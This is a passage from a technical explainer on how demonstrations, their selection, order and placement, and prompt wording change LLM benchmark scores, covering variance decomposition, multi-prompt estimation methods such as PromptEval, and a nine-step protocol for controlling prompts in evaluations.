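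They first found that common evaluation software, such as OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, scored GSM8K by taking the last number in a reply as the answer, even when the prompt required a boxed answer. If a model puts the correct answer, 18, in the box and adds "from 9 eggs at 2 dollars each", the software takes 2 as the answer and marks the reply wrong. Traditional demonstrations end with a sentence such as "So the answer is 18", and a model that copies this ending puts the right number last. The fault therefore lowered scores mainly for prompts without demonstrations.

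When Cheng and colleagues changed the rule to read the box, the prompt without demonstrations outscored all the others. Under the faulty rule, the demonstrations had been helping with the form of the answer. Cheng and colleagues also kept the faulty rule and replaced parts of the demonstrations with "xxx", first the questions, then the reasoning and finally the closing sentence. Accuracy fell at each step until it reached the level without demonstrations.

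Under the corrected rule, adding eight demonstrations from the training questions mostly left scores unchanged or lowered them, across several ways of choosing the demonstrations. The few gains from using other numbers of demonstrations were around 0.2%. Demonstrations with worked solutions by the stronger models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max gave better results than ordinary ones but seldom beat using none. The weaker models Llama 3.2 1B and the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B improved significantly with demonstrations even under the corrected rule.

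Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly ignore the examples, since replacing half the words in them with "XXX" made little difference. The result comes from two well-known mathematics benchmarks and a prompt that already specified the form of the answer. Some of the problems had probably leaked into Qwen's training data, which would also make examples less useful.

A mismatch between the form of a model's answers and the form the scoring expects may also explain a strange result in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Zhao and Huang, 2025). The study tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and on GSM-Plus-Mini, a set of altered GSM8K problems. With four random demonstrations, the model scored 82.2% on GSM8K and 66.9% on the altered problems, which are evidently harder. Without demonstrations, it scored 53.5% and 65.1%. A model that solves 65%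 of the harder set should solve more than 53.5% of the easier one, so the form of its answers probably accounts for much of the 28.7-point drop on GSM8K.

Outside mathematics, the results vary by task. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compares text classification prompts with and without four demonstrations. Adding the demonstrations raised Qwen3 8B's score on sarcasm detection by 10.3 points when the model answered directly, but lowered its score on a question-sorting task by 4.27%. What counts as sarcasm depends partly on who labelled the data, so demonstrations may teach the model the labellers' conventions.

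*TransMode-LLM* (2026) found that examples usually improved predictions of how people travel, though not always for strong reasoning models. The comparison favoured examples because it used whichever number of them, from one to ten, worked best for each model. In *Absurd World* (2026), a test of reasoning with altered rules about the world, adding examples consistently lowered accuracy. The reasoning models already scored 100% without them.

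### Choosing the demonstrations

A correct demonstration can lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues define a demonstration's usefulness as the model's error rate without it minus the error rate with it, so a harmful demonstration has a negative value. To create harmful but correct examples, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" in film reviews and updated the label from positive to negative. As they replaced more of the 32 demonstrations with edited ones, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the score without any demonstrations. The models included Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

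The prompts also stated the task explicitly, so failure to identify the task is an unlikely cause. Qiu and colleagues suggest that many examples with reversed meanings lead the model to apply the same reversal to the test question. They found similar losses when they added irrelevant facts to logic problems and irrelevant numbers to mathematics problems, especially with smaller models and harder tasks.

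Evaluators choose demonstrations in several ways:

| Method | How it works | Same demonstrations for every question? |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draws k examples from the training questions | Yes, if the evaluator draws once |
| Fixed | Uses a set that someone chose or wrote in advance | Yes |
| Nearest neighbour | Takes the k examples most similar to the test question | No |
| Diverse | Looks for examples that differ from each other, often while staying close to the test question | Depends on the version |
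| Learned | Searches for sets that give high accuracy on validation questions | Depends on the version |

To measure similarity, software converts each text into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates the cosine of the angle between two vectors. One method in the study by Xiao and colleagues picks examples one at a time and balances similarity against diversity. After the first pick, which is the nearest neighbour, it chooses the example x with the highest value of

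α · sim(x, question) + (1 − α) · (1 − average sim(x, examples already chosen))

In this example, the test review reads "The battery life is not bad at all", there are two demonstrations, and α = 0.5. The similarities are invented.

| Candidate | Label | Similarity to test review | Similarity to first pick | Score for second pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The battery life is bad." | negative | 0.92 | first pick | first pick |
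| "Battery life is bad and the screen is dim." | negative | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.465 |
| "Not bad at all for the price." | positive | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| "I love this keyboard." | positive | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.550 |

The nearest-neighbour method selects the first two reviews, both negative, while the balanced method selects the first and third, one negative and one positive. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 60% after the balanced pair, and the second negative label in the nearest-neighbour pair lowers the log-odds of "positive" by 1.0 through majority label bias. The probability falls to 36%, and the prediction changes from positive to negative, even though all the demonstrations are labelled correctly. Contextual calibration would restore the right answer in this example because the bias is the same for every question.

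The choice of demonstrations matters far more for some tasks than for others. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, that Xiao and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B with four demonstrations. SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and GeoQuery tests the writing of database queries that answer questions about geography. The third method builds a varied pool of 100 examples and then takes the nearest ones from it.

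| Method | SST-2 | GSM8K | SQuAD | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.3 | 82.2 | 76.0 | 12.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 94.1 | 82.0 | 73.5 | 62.8 |
| Nearest in a varied pool | 91.5 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 33.8 |
| Balance of similarity and diversity | 92.8 | 81.7 | 73.3 | 71.1 |

The methods differ by half a point on GSM8K and by almost 59 points on GeoQuery. Demonstrations can both show the answer format and teach the task, which helps to explain this difference. On SQuAD, a single random demonstration raised accuracy from 42.3% to 68.6%, since scoring required an exact match and one example was enough to show the format. On GeoQuery, one random demonstration gave 2.6% and one nearest neighbour gave 37.1%, because the model had to learn how to write queries for this database and only a similar example showed the relevant part.

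For reasoning tasks, questions similar to the test question can be poor examples. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* that on geometry, number theory and detective stories, the most similar demonstrations did worse than both the least similar ones and an unselected set. Two problems can share most of their words and still need different solution methods.

Choosing examples separately for each question also changes what the score measures. On GeoQuery, the same model scored 12.5% or 71.1% depending on the method used to search for examples. The second score measures the model together with the embedding method, the search rule and the collection of solved questions. If the collection contains a near copy of the test question, the model may only have to change a name. Such a score is useful to someone who will run the same search in practice, but it is misleading in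 a comparison of models, especially if another evaluator used a fixed set of examples or a smaller collection.

Learned selection adds another component, because it uses the model's own results to find good examples. Purohit, V and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, present a method called CASE. A collection of 1,000 examples contains about eight trillion different sets of five, far too many to test. CASE treats each set as an arm of a bandit problem, as FormatSpread does with formats. It predicts a set's accuracy from how similar its examples are to the validation questions, with a learned weight for each example. In every round it

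1. keeps a list of the best sets so far and a short list of challengers,
2. runs the model with the set whose result would best settle a close comparison, and
3. updates the weights.

CASE needed 87% fewer model calls than earlier methods. It can still choose among the best demonstration sets for each question at test time, so the search remains part of the system being evaluated.

### Where the demonstrations go

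An evaluator can put the same demonstrations in different parts of the prompt. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, compared four positions: the start and end of the system prompt, and the start and end of the user message. They tested ten open models with 1.5B to 72B parameters on eight tasks, always with the same five demonstrations in the same order.

Placing demonstrations at the start of the prompt gave the most stable and accurate results, with gains of up to six points. Placing them at the end of the user message changed more than 30% of predictions on question-answering tasks without improving accuracy. The paper's introduction mentions swings of 20 and 50 points, which seem to be extreme cases. Larger models were generally less sensitive to placement. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, moving the demonstrations from the start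 of the user message to the start of the system prompt changed under 10% of predictions for Llama 3 70B and over 20% for the 3B version.

The end of the user message is an odd place for demonstrations because it puts them after the test question, while the other three positions put them before it. Five other questions with answers then separate the test question from the model's reply. Some of the flips may come from confusion about which question still needs an answer, rather than from position itself.

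No position was best for every model. On ARC, the smaller models did best with the demonstrations at the start of the system prompt, but Qwen 72B did marginally better with them at the end of the user message. Cobbina and Zhou also report that moving the demonstrations changed over 90% of predictions on GSM8K for nearly all models. A model that solves most of these problems with the demonstrations in either position cannot change 90% of its final answers, so this figure probably includes differences in wording or replies that the software could not parse.

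With an instruction-tuned model, the evaluator must also choose whether to put the demonstrations in one message or present them as earlier user and assistant turns, separated by role markers instead of the delimiter. The evaluation program lm-evaluation-harness uses separate turns by default when it applies a chat template, but a setting switches this off, according to its *Chat Templates* documentation.

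Two evaluators can therefore use the same demonstrations and template but send different prompts. In the forum post *Add fewshot_as_multiturn column*, djstrong asked the Open LLM Leaderboard to list the layout next to each score, because two sets of results looked identical without it. The staff replied that they ran all chat models with demonstrations as earlier turns.

Demonstrations written as earlier chat turns may show the form of the answer more strongly, because they put short replies in the position where the model's own reply will go. The experiments by Westerhoff and colleagues fit this idea. A chat template lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy far less when the demonstration had its own turns, although the layout was not the only change.

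### Prompts with hundreds of demonstrations

Longer context windows allow hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, which might make their selection and order matter less. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested this mainly on five classification datasets with 6 to 151 labels. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a long-context version of Llama 2 7B by an average of 36.8 points.

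Order mattered less in the longer prompts. Shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many predictions as shuffling ten. Higher accuracy may explain part of this, because a model that is right on most questions in every order has fewer answers left to change. The selection method also mattered less. On Banking77, choosing examples by keyword search instead of at random gained 51.5 points with one demonstration and 4.9 points with 1,500.

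Grouping demonstrations by label can still sharply lower accuracy. When Bertsch and colleagues sorted 1,169 demonstrations this way, accuracy on one dataset fell by 25.7 points. A random shuffle almost never produces this order, but software that reads demonstrations in sequence from a training file sorted by label would.

The accuracy of two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, levelled off fairly early as the number of demonstrations grew, but further demonstrations continued to reduce the number of invalid labels they produced. At least some of the benefit for these models therefore came from learning which labels existed.

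Later work on small models suggests one way order effects can cancel out. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), reordering 12 demonstrations left the average margin between competing answers unchanged. Some attention heads gave more weight to later demonstrations, while others counteracted them. A matching example near the test question still had a stronger influence than one placed early. Fine-tuning Qwen3 4B on prompts with many demonstrations did not strengthen the counteracting heads.

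Reasoning tasks show the opposite trend. Chung and colleagues put up to 128 worked solutions in the prompt and measured accuracy under five random orders. The standard deviation across orders stayed low for classification but grew with the number of demonstrations for mathematics and detective stories. With five orders, a standard deviation is uncertain by about a third, but the pattern also appeared with a second, independently drawn set of demonstrations. Ordering the demonstrations so that the topic changed gradually improved accuracy by up to 5.42 points on one mathematics task with 64 demonstrations.

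In models without a separate reasoning phase, including Llama 3.3 70B, adding more worked examples made results unstable and often lowered accuracy. Reasoning models improved with more examples. Qwen3 14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, while it wrote 24% fewer reasoning tokens. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that strong models gain nothing from worked examples, but their tests used far fewer examples and mostly models without a reasoning phase. Qwen3 14B's gain is also measured from a prompt with 16 examples rather than none.

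## What a benchmark score stands for when the prompt can vary

A score of 77% describes one model on one set of questions with one prompt. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as how the model would do on similar questions, or for users who word their requests differently. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which applies to a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which applies to the larger population of similar questions. Prompts need a similar distinction, but with more than two categories.

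### Four quantities a score could estimate

Let A(p) be a model's accuracy on a benchmark with prompt p.

| Quantity | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-prompt accuracy | A(p₀) for one stated prompt p₀ | Which of two models does better under these exact conditions? |
| Average accuracy | The mean of A(p) over a stated set of prompts | How well will the model do in ordinary use? |
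| Worst-case accuracy | The lowest A(p) in the set | What can users rely on, however they word the request? |
| Best elicited accuracy | The highest A(p) that a stated amount of effort can find | Could the model do something dangerous if someone tried hard to make it? |

Most published scores measure accuracy with one fixed prompt, but readers often treat them as averages over many prompts. The two can differ systematically. In *DOVE*, a collection of 250 million model predictions, Habba, Arviv and colleagues compared the benchmark's original prompt with many alternatives. In 35 of MMLU's 57 subjects, Mistral 7B's score with the original prompt was more than one standard deviation above its average over all the prompts.

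How well an average score predicts performance depends on which prompts it covers. If half the prompts contain typos, the average predicts performance for people who often make typos. To predict performance in ordinary use, the evaluator has to weight each kind of prompt by how often people write it, and few evaluators know those frequencies.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, argue for reporting how a model performs with the worst wording of each query. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each query in a small benchmark of user requests and corrected them by hand. A judge model then compared each reply with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 2 70B's win rate averaged 29.2% over the original queries and their paraphrases. It was 9.4% with the worst wording of each query and 54.9% with the best.

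These extremes come from choosing the wording separately for each query rather than one prompt for the whole benchmark. The invented results below show how much difference this can make (1 is right, 0 is wrong).

| Question | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
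| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | |

In this example, every prompt, including the worst, scores 50%. If a question counts as correct only when the model gets it right with every prompt, the score is 25%. If it counts when the model gets it right with at least one prompt, the score is 75%. The 25% figure is useful to someone who needs a right answer to a particular question however it is worded, but it is not the accuracy of any single prompt.

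The worst-case figure is the lowest of eleven results, and a twelfth could be lower, so it is not the lower bound on performance that Cao and colleagues call it. A low figure still shows that a model is unreliable. In a comment to NIST, Princeton University researchers also argue for treating reliability as a goal separate from accuracy, based on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

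For a dangerous capability, the highest score across prompts matters most. If a model fails to write a working cyberattack with a plain prompt, a more persistent user may still get one from it. The best score an evaluator finds is therefore only a lower limit on what the model can do, and a low one supports a claim of safety only if the evaluator searched at least as hard as a likely attacker would. When attackers can check each attempt, for example by testing whether the code breaks into a system, the best result on each task is the relevant figure. That figure is misleading for multiple-choice questions, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which prompt produced the right one.

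### Whether a shared prompt makes a comparison fair

Evaluators often defend a single fixed prompt on grounds of fairness. The argument runs:

1. A comparison is fair if both models face the same conditions.
2. Models that receive the same prompt face the same conditions.
3. The prompt then affects both scores equally, so the difference between them comes from the models.

Whether it is fair to compare models on the same prompt depends on the purpose. A company needs this comparison if it will use the same fixed prompt with whichever model it buys. If it can adapt the prompt to the model, a comparison that puts equal effort into adapting the prompt for each model would be more useful.

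Using the same wording for every model also does not quite create the same conditions. Chat templates differ between models, so the rendered prompts usually differ too.

The claim that the prompt affects both scores equally is the weakest. Write the score of model m with prompt p as

S(m, p) = a(m) + b(p) + c(m, p)

where a is the model's general level, b is the part of the prompt's effect that all models share, and c is the part specific to this model and prompt. With a shared prompt, the difference between models 1 and 2 is

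S(1, p) − S(2, p) = a(1) − a(2) + c(1, p) − c(2, p)

The shared effect b cancels, which is a real advantage over giving the models unrelated prompts. The specific effects remain.

In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a judge model score four similar models using 100 judging prompts. Some prompts consistently produced higher scores for all the models, but the ranking of the four still changed in 36% of the prompts.

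The effect of a prompt also depends heavily on the model being tested. In Habba and colleagues' data, one model did best when Greek letters labelled the options, while Mistral did better with two other kinds of label. Cao and colleagues measured agreement between models with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all models rank a query's wordings in the same order. It averaged 0.24 for their seven models, while random rankings would average 0.14. They report stronger agreement within families, at 0.44 for three Llama models and 0.55 for two Gemma models. But random rankings would average 0.33 for three models and 0.50 for two, so even related models agreed only slightly more than chance.

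The choice of prompt matters most when models have similar scores. Maia Polo and colleagues tested 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates and found no templates that were consistently better or worse across the models. Llama 3 70B Instruct still came first with every template, because its lead was larger than the templates' effects on individual models' scores.

Agent benchmarks have the same problem with harnesses. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reanalysed 17 models under six harnesses on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The effect specific to each combination of model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the difference between two models under the same harness has an uncertainty of about √2 × 3.5 = 4.9 points from this source alone. The leaderboard's own error intervals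 did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. After Messing added the uncertainty from the tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

An obvious alternative is to tune the prompt for each model and compare the best scores. This replaces one bias with another, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If K prompts are equally good and their scores vary with standard deviation σ, the expected inflation is

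E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] · σ

where each Z is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. With σ = 1.6 points, the best of ten prompts comes out 2.5 points too high on average, and the best of 100 comes out 4.0 points too high. A developer who tries 100 prompts for its own model and ten for a rival's gains 1.5 points from this alone. Choosing the prompt on separate questions removes the inflation, but the model that received more effort may still have a better prompt.

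The same thing happens when a developer submits many versions of a model and publishes only the best result. Messing cites Singh and colleagues' finding that 27 private versions of Llama 4 were tested before launch on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' replies. If a single judge model with one prompt replaced the voters on a sample of 4,676 comparisons, picking the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 56 rating points. That would raise the expected win rate in an even match from 50% to 58%. Averaging over three judges and five judging prompts would reduce the gain to 32 points.

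Comparing two models with one shared prompt therefore shows only that one did better than the other with that prompt. Testing both with the same several prompts supports a broader conclusion, because prompt effects shared by both models still cancel and effects specific to each model partly average out.

### Splitting the variance into questions and prompts

Accuracy varies across questions and, for a given question, across prompts. Romanou and colleagues separate these two sources of variation by splitting the variance of the individual right and wrong answers.

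Let pᵢ be the share of prompts with which the model answers question i correctly, and p̄ the average of these shares. An answer that is 1 or 0 has variance p̄(1 − p̄). Adding and subtracting the mean of pᵢ² splits it in two:

p̄(1 − p̄) = [mean(pᵢ²) − p̄²] + [mean(pᵢ) − mean(pᵢ²)]

The first bracket, the item part, is the variance of the shares pᵢ. It is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second bracket, the prompt part, is the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). It is zero if no question ever changes between right and wrong.

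In the invented example, the shares are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with an average of 0.5. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The item part is (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125, and the prompt part is (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.125. Half the variance comes from the prompts, although all four prompts give the same score, because the prompt part measures items switching between right and wrong, and these switches can cancel in the average.

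Romanou and colleagues add up both parts over several benchmarks and report the prompt part as a share of the total. The share was about half for most of their open models and more than 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which also had less variance overall. Their edits included heavy typos as well as format changes, so these shares do not measure the effect of format alone.

Prompts also accounted for a larger share of the variance on some benchmarks than on others. Their share was more than half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between questions were the main source of variance on ARC and three other benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have nearly mastered MMLU and GPQA, so models now differ mainly in their robustness to wording. Guessing seems a better explanation for some of the GPQA result. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time,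 which gives a variance due to prompts of 0.19, close to the maximum of 0.25. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the open models in the study, scored only 29.3% on GPQA in tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.

Ordinary variation between runs also inflates the part of the variation attributed to prompts. If a model answers a question correctly half the time whatever the wording, the calculation attributes all of this variation to the prompts. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they describe their figure as an upper bound on the effect of the edits. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs because "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor". Repeated runs let researchers separate the variation between runs from the rest, a distinction that *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also draws.

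Messing reports a much smaller share for prompts. In a test of three models on 200 MMLU questions with four prompts, prompt effects made up only 2.7% of the variance, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. The two results are compatible, partly because Messing studied the variance of the average score and not of single answers. In simplified form, with N questions and V prompts, the variance of the average is

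Var(score) = σ²(question)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(flip)/(N · V)

Here σ²(prompt) covers effects that raise or lower the whole score, and σ²(flip) covers changes in the results on individual questions that have no common direction. Suppose the question variance is 0.12, the flip variance is 0.05, and prompts shift the whole score with a standard deviation of one point (a variance of 0.0001). Prompts then account for 29% of the variance in single answers, but only 13% of the variance in the average over 200 questions and four prompts, because most of the flips cancel.

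The prompt term does not shrink as N grows. With one prompt and 14,000 questions, the usual standard error in this example would be about 0.3 points, but the one-point uncertainty from the prompt would remain. In a simulation with Chatbot Arena data, Messing found that 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for a single judge and prompt.

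Messing's 2.7% also depends on which prompts are included. A fifth prompt did not ask for a letter, and the output limit cut off many of its replies. Messing excluded it because all the prompts had to request the same form of answer. Including it and marking the cut-off replies wrong would have raised the share for prompts to 70%.

### Why the spread exaggerates

The spread in scores that chance alone produces depends on the number of questions and prompts. Suppose the model gets one question in five right with half of all prompts, and its results on the other questions are the same with every prompt. The average variance due to the prompt is then 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 per question. On 200 questions, each score has a standard error of √(0.05/200), or 1.6 points. This is smaller than the usual standard error because all prompts use the same questions, so differences in difficulty do not contribute.

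If the toss-ups flip independently, the expected spread grows with the number of prompts:

| Number of prompts | Expected spread in standard errors | Expected spread in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| 365 | 5.9 | 9.3 |

The prompts would rank differently on a new set of questions, so a spread of this kind would not show which prompts are good.

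The score gaps between dates that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found on GSM8K, apparently with only about 132 questions, could have arisen this way. If the same share of questions were toss-ups and flipped independently from date to date, the expected gap over a year of dates would be about 11 points on 132 questions, more than the reported average of 7.75. On the full 1,319 questions, it would be under four points.

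MMLU shows the same effect of sample size. Maia Polo and colleagues found small spreads over the whole benchmark but spreads of around ten points within single subjects for most models. A subject has about 250 questions on average. If one in five is a toss-up, flips alone would produce a spread of about seven points over 100 templates. On the full benchmark of 14,000 questions, flips alone would give an expected spread of only 0.6 points over ten prompts. Su and colleagues measured far larger spreads when they changed the delimiter, and spreads that large need another explanation.

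The standard deviation across prompts is a better summary because it does not grow systematically as the evaluator adds prompts. It also lets the evaluator correct for flips. If the scores of ten prompts on 200 questions have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, their variance is 4.0. If the prompt part is 0.05, flips account for 2.5 of that variance. The remaining 1.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2 points for effects that should carry over to other questions.

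### Estimating the whole distribution

Testing 100 templates on every question costs 100 times as much as an ordinary evaluation. PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues propose, tests a small share of the combinations and predicts the rest. It borrows a model from educational testing, where it predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly from the student's ability and the question's difficulty. In PromptEval, the prompt template takes the place of the student:

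P(right answer with template i on question j) = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

The parameter θᵢ is higher for templates that work well, and βⱼ is higher for difficult questions. A template with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of success on a question with β = 0 and a 27% chance on one with β = 2. Each result therefore helps estimate both θᵢ and βⱼ. PromptEval can also predict θ from features of the template, such as its punctuation or an embedding of its text, so that results from one template help estimate θ for similar templates.

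The method works as follows:

1. Among the templates with the fewest results so far, pick one at random.
2. Among the questions not yet tried with that template, pick one with the fewest results, and run the model.
3. Repeat until the budget runs out, then fit θ and β by logistic regression.
4. Estimate each template's score from its observed answers and the predicted probabilities for the remaining questions.
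5. Read the median and other quantiles from the estimated scores.

The balanced sampling in the first two steps matters because purely random sampling would leave some templates with hardly any results.

If a template has results for 20 of 200 questions, with 15 right, and the model predicts an average success rate of 70% on the other 180, the template's estimated score is 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 70% = 70.5%. Using only the observed answers would give 75%, with a much larger error.

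Maia Polo and colleagues checked the estimates against complete results from MMLU and two collections of language and reasoning tasks. Estimates of the median were accurate with 200 runs per task, less than 1% of all combinations on MMLU, but extreme quantiles needed more runs. The method accurately estimated quantiles across 100 MMLU templates with as many runs as two to four ordinary evaluations.

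They interpret the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what an inexperienced user might get. These interpretations hold only if the templates resemble what such people write. Many of the templates differ only in punctuation and spacing, which experts and beginners probably choose about equally well.

The basic model also assumes that a template that helps with one question helps with all of them. It cannot represent the flips in the invented example, where prompts A and B suit question 2 and prompts C and D suit question 3. Such flips mostly cancel out, so ignoring them has little effect on the median, but it may be one reason the extremes are harder to estimate.

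### A second score for stability

Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *CreditAudit*, propose publishing two numbers per model. They run each model with T system prompts on GPQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro, and average the three accuracies to get one score Sₜ per system prompt. The two numbers are the mean and the standard deviation of these scores:

μ = (S₁ + … + S_T)/T

σ = √(((S₁ − μ)² + … + (S_T − μ)²)/(T − 1))

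The fluctuation σ ranged from 0.63 to 2.63 points across models, and differed even between models with similar means. Song and colleagues convert it into grades modelled on credit ratings. The steadiest quarter of models gets AAA, the next two quarters get AA and A, and the least steady quarter gets BBB. They recommend first ruling out models with a high σ, then choosing the remaining model with the highest mean μ.

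The two numbers give more information than a single score, but the grades can mislead. A quarter of the models will get BBB even if all of them are stable, and a model's grade can change when someone adds other models to the comparison. Stability also doesn't make a model good, since a model that always chose option A would have a fluctuation of zero and a grade of AAA.

Part of σ comes from answers flipping between right and wrong on a limited number of questions. If one in five of 600 questions were a toss-up, these flips alone would produce a σ of about 0.9 points, which is within the range that separates the grades. Some system prompts also ask the model to be concise, verify its answer or output only a letter. These instructions can change how much reasoning the model writes and whether the software can read its answer, so σ measures more than sensitivity to neutral wording.

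### What thousands of prompts per question add

Most studies change one part of the prompt at a time, so they cannot show how the parts interact. Habba and colleagues combined six kinds of option label, seven separators between options, six option orders, 13 instruction wordings, and either zero or five demonstrations, giving 6,552 prompts per question. They tested these prompts on 100 questions from each of 78 datasets, using five open models from 2023 and 2024 with 1B to 8B parameters, which took about 5,000 hours of GPU time.

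The most extreme result is for OLMoE, whose accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text, ranged from 1% to 99%. Guessing would score about 25%, so ignorance cannot explain a score of 1%, but the order of the answer options probably does. One of the orders tested always puts the correct option first, so a model that always picked the first option would get every question right with that order and could get almost none right with another. With 6,552 prompts and 100 questions, chance alone would also produce a spread of about 17 points if the model had a 50% chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly and its other answers stayed the same.

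Averaging scores over the other parts of a prompt gives a more reliable measure of one part's effect. To measure the effect of instruction wording, for example, Habba and colleagues averaged each wording's accuracy over all labels, separators, orders and numbers of demonstrations. Mistral's accuracy still differed by 8 points between wordings. The range of scores was narrower with five demonstrations than with none, but it exceeded 20 points on several datasets.

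Habba and colleagues also used the collection to simulate an evaluator who looks for the best prompt with results for only some of the combinations. Choosing the complete prompt with the highest observed score became reliable only after tens of millions of results, because many combinations scored high by luck. Choosing the best label, separator, order and wording separately worked better with far fewer results, because each choice was based on an average over many prompts.

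Some questions got right answers with every prompt, and others got wrong answers with every prompt. Failing a question under thousands of wordings and layouts is much stronger evidence that a model cannot answer it than failing under one. But an error in the answer key would produce the same consistent failure, and the prompts did not ask for extended reasoning, which might have helped.

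## How an evaluation should control the prompt

An evaluator can choose the prompts in advance, record them, and include the variation in scores between prompts in the uncertainty. The steps below are in the order they should be done, because later choices depend on earlier ones.

### A protocol in nine steps

1. State whether the score should estimate fixed-prompt, average, worst-case or best elicited accuracy. This decides whether to use one prompt, a sample of prompts or a search.
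2. Save the rendered prompt for every question, as text and as token numbers, and publish it with the raw outputs and the software versions. The text alone can hide a doubled start token. With a commercial model only the provider sees the rendered prompt, so the evaluator saves the messages, the settings and the exact model identifier.
3. Fix the date in the template or remove it. If a provider inserts the date, run all models on the same days. Testing one model this week and another next week would mix any effect of the date with the difference between the models.
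4. Choose the system prompt deliberately. The developer's default shows the model as its developer intended, while a common system prompt shows how each model would behave in one particular product. Neither is neutral, because the same system prompt can hurt one model and barely affect another. Leaving the slot empty can trigger the template's own default.
5. Try the extraction rule on real outputs from every model and prompt, read the replies it rejects, and report parseability next to accuracy. Settle the rule before looking at test scores. An evaluator who repairs it only when a favoured model does badly will bias the comparison.
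6. Draw several formats and several demonstration sets at random from lists written in advance. All of the prompts should request the same form of answer, or the variation between them will include differences in what the software can read.
7. Give every model and every baseline the same tuning effort, on questions outside the test set. This covers the number of prompts tried, the sampling temperature, the reply limit and the reasoning effort. Neglected baselines made some gains from reinforcement learning look far larger than they were.
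8. Give all models the same questions with the same prompts, and compare them question by question. Differences in difficulty then cancel.
9. Report the average with an interval that includes the variation between prompts, and say how many prompts went into it.

### Two models, 20 prompts and 2,400 runs each

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two models has the higher average accuracy on a benchmark with 2,000 test questions, and can afford 2,400 runs per model. The evaluator builds 20 prompts, each with its own randomly drawn format and its own set of five demonstrations. (Combining five formats with four demonstration sets would also give 20 prompts, but only four draws of demonstrations.)

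The evaluator uses the first 400 runs per model for development questions, 20 for each prompt. The extraction rule finds an answer in 99% of one model's replies and 91% of the other's. Most of the rejected replies contain a clear answer in bold type, so the evaluator changes the rule to ignore the asterisks that mark bold, checks it on the saved replies, and does not change it again.

There are several ways to spend the other 2,000 runs. For each question and prompt, let the gap be 1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. With N questions, V prompts and R runs per model, the squared standard error of the average gap is roughly

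σ²(question)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(rest)/R

Suppose the question variance is 0.12, the remaining variance is 0.08, and prompts shift the gap with a standard deviation of two points (a variance of 0.0004).

| Design | Questions | Prompts | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for every question | 2,000 | 1 | 2.2 points |
| Every prompt on the same 100 questions | 100 | 20 | 3.5 points |
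| A different 100 questions for each prompt | 2,000 | 20 | 1.1 points |

The last design is the most precise and uses the same amount of compute as the others. With a single prompt, the usual formula would give a standard error of only 1.0 points, because it leaves out the prompt term.

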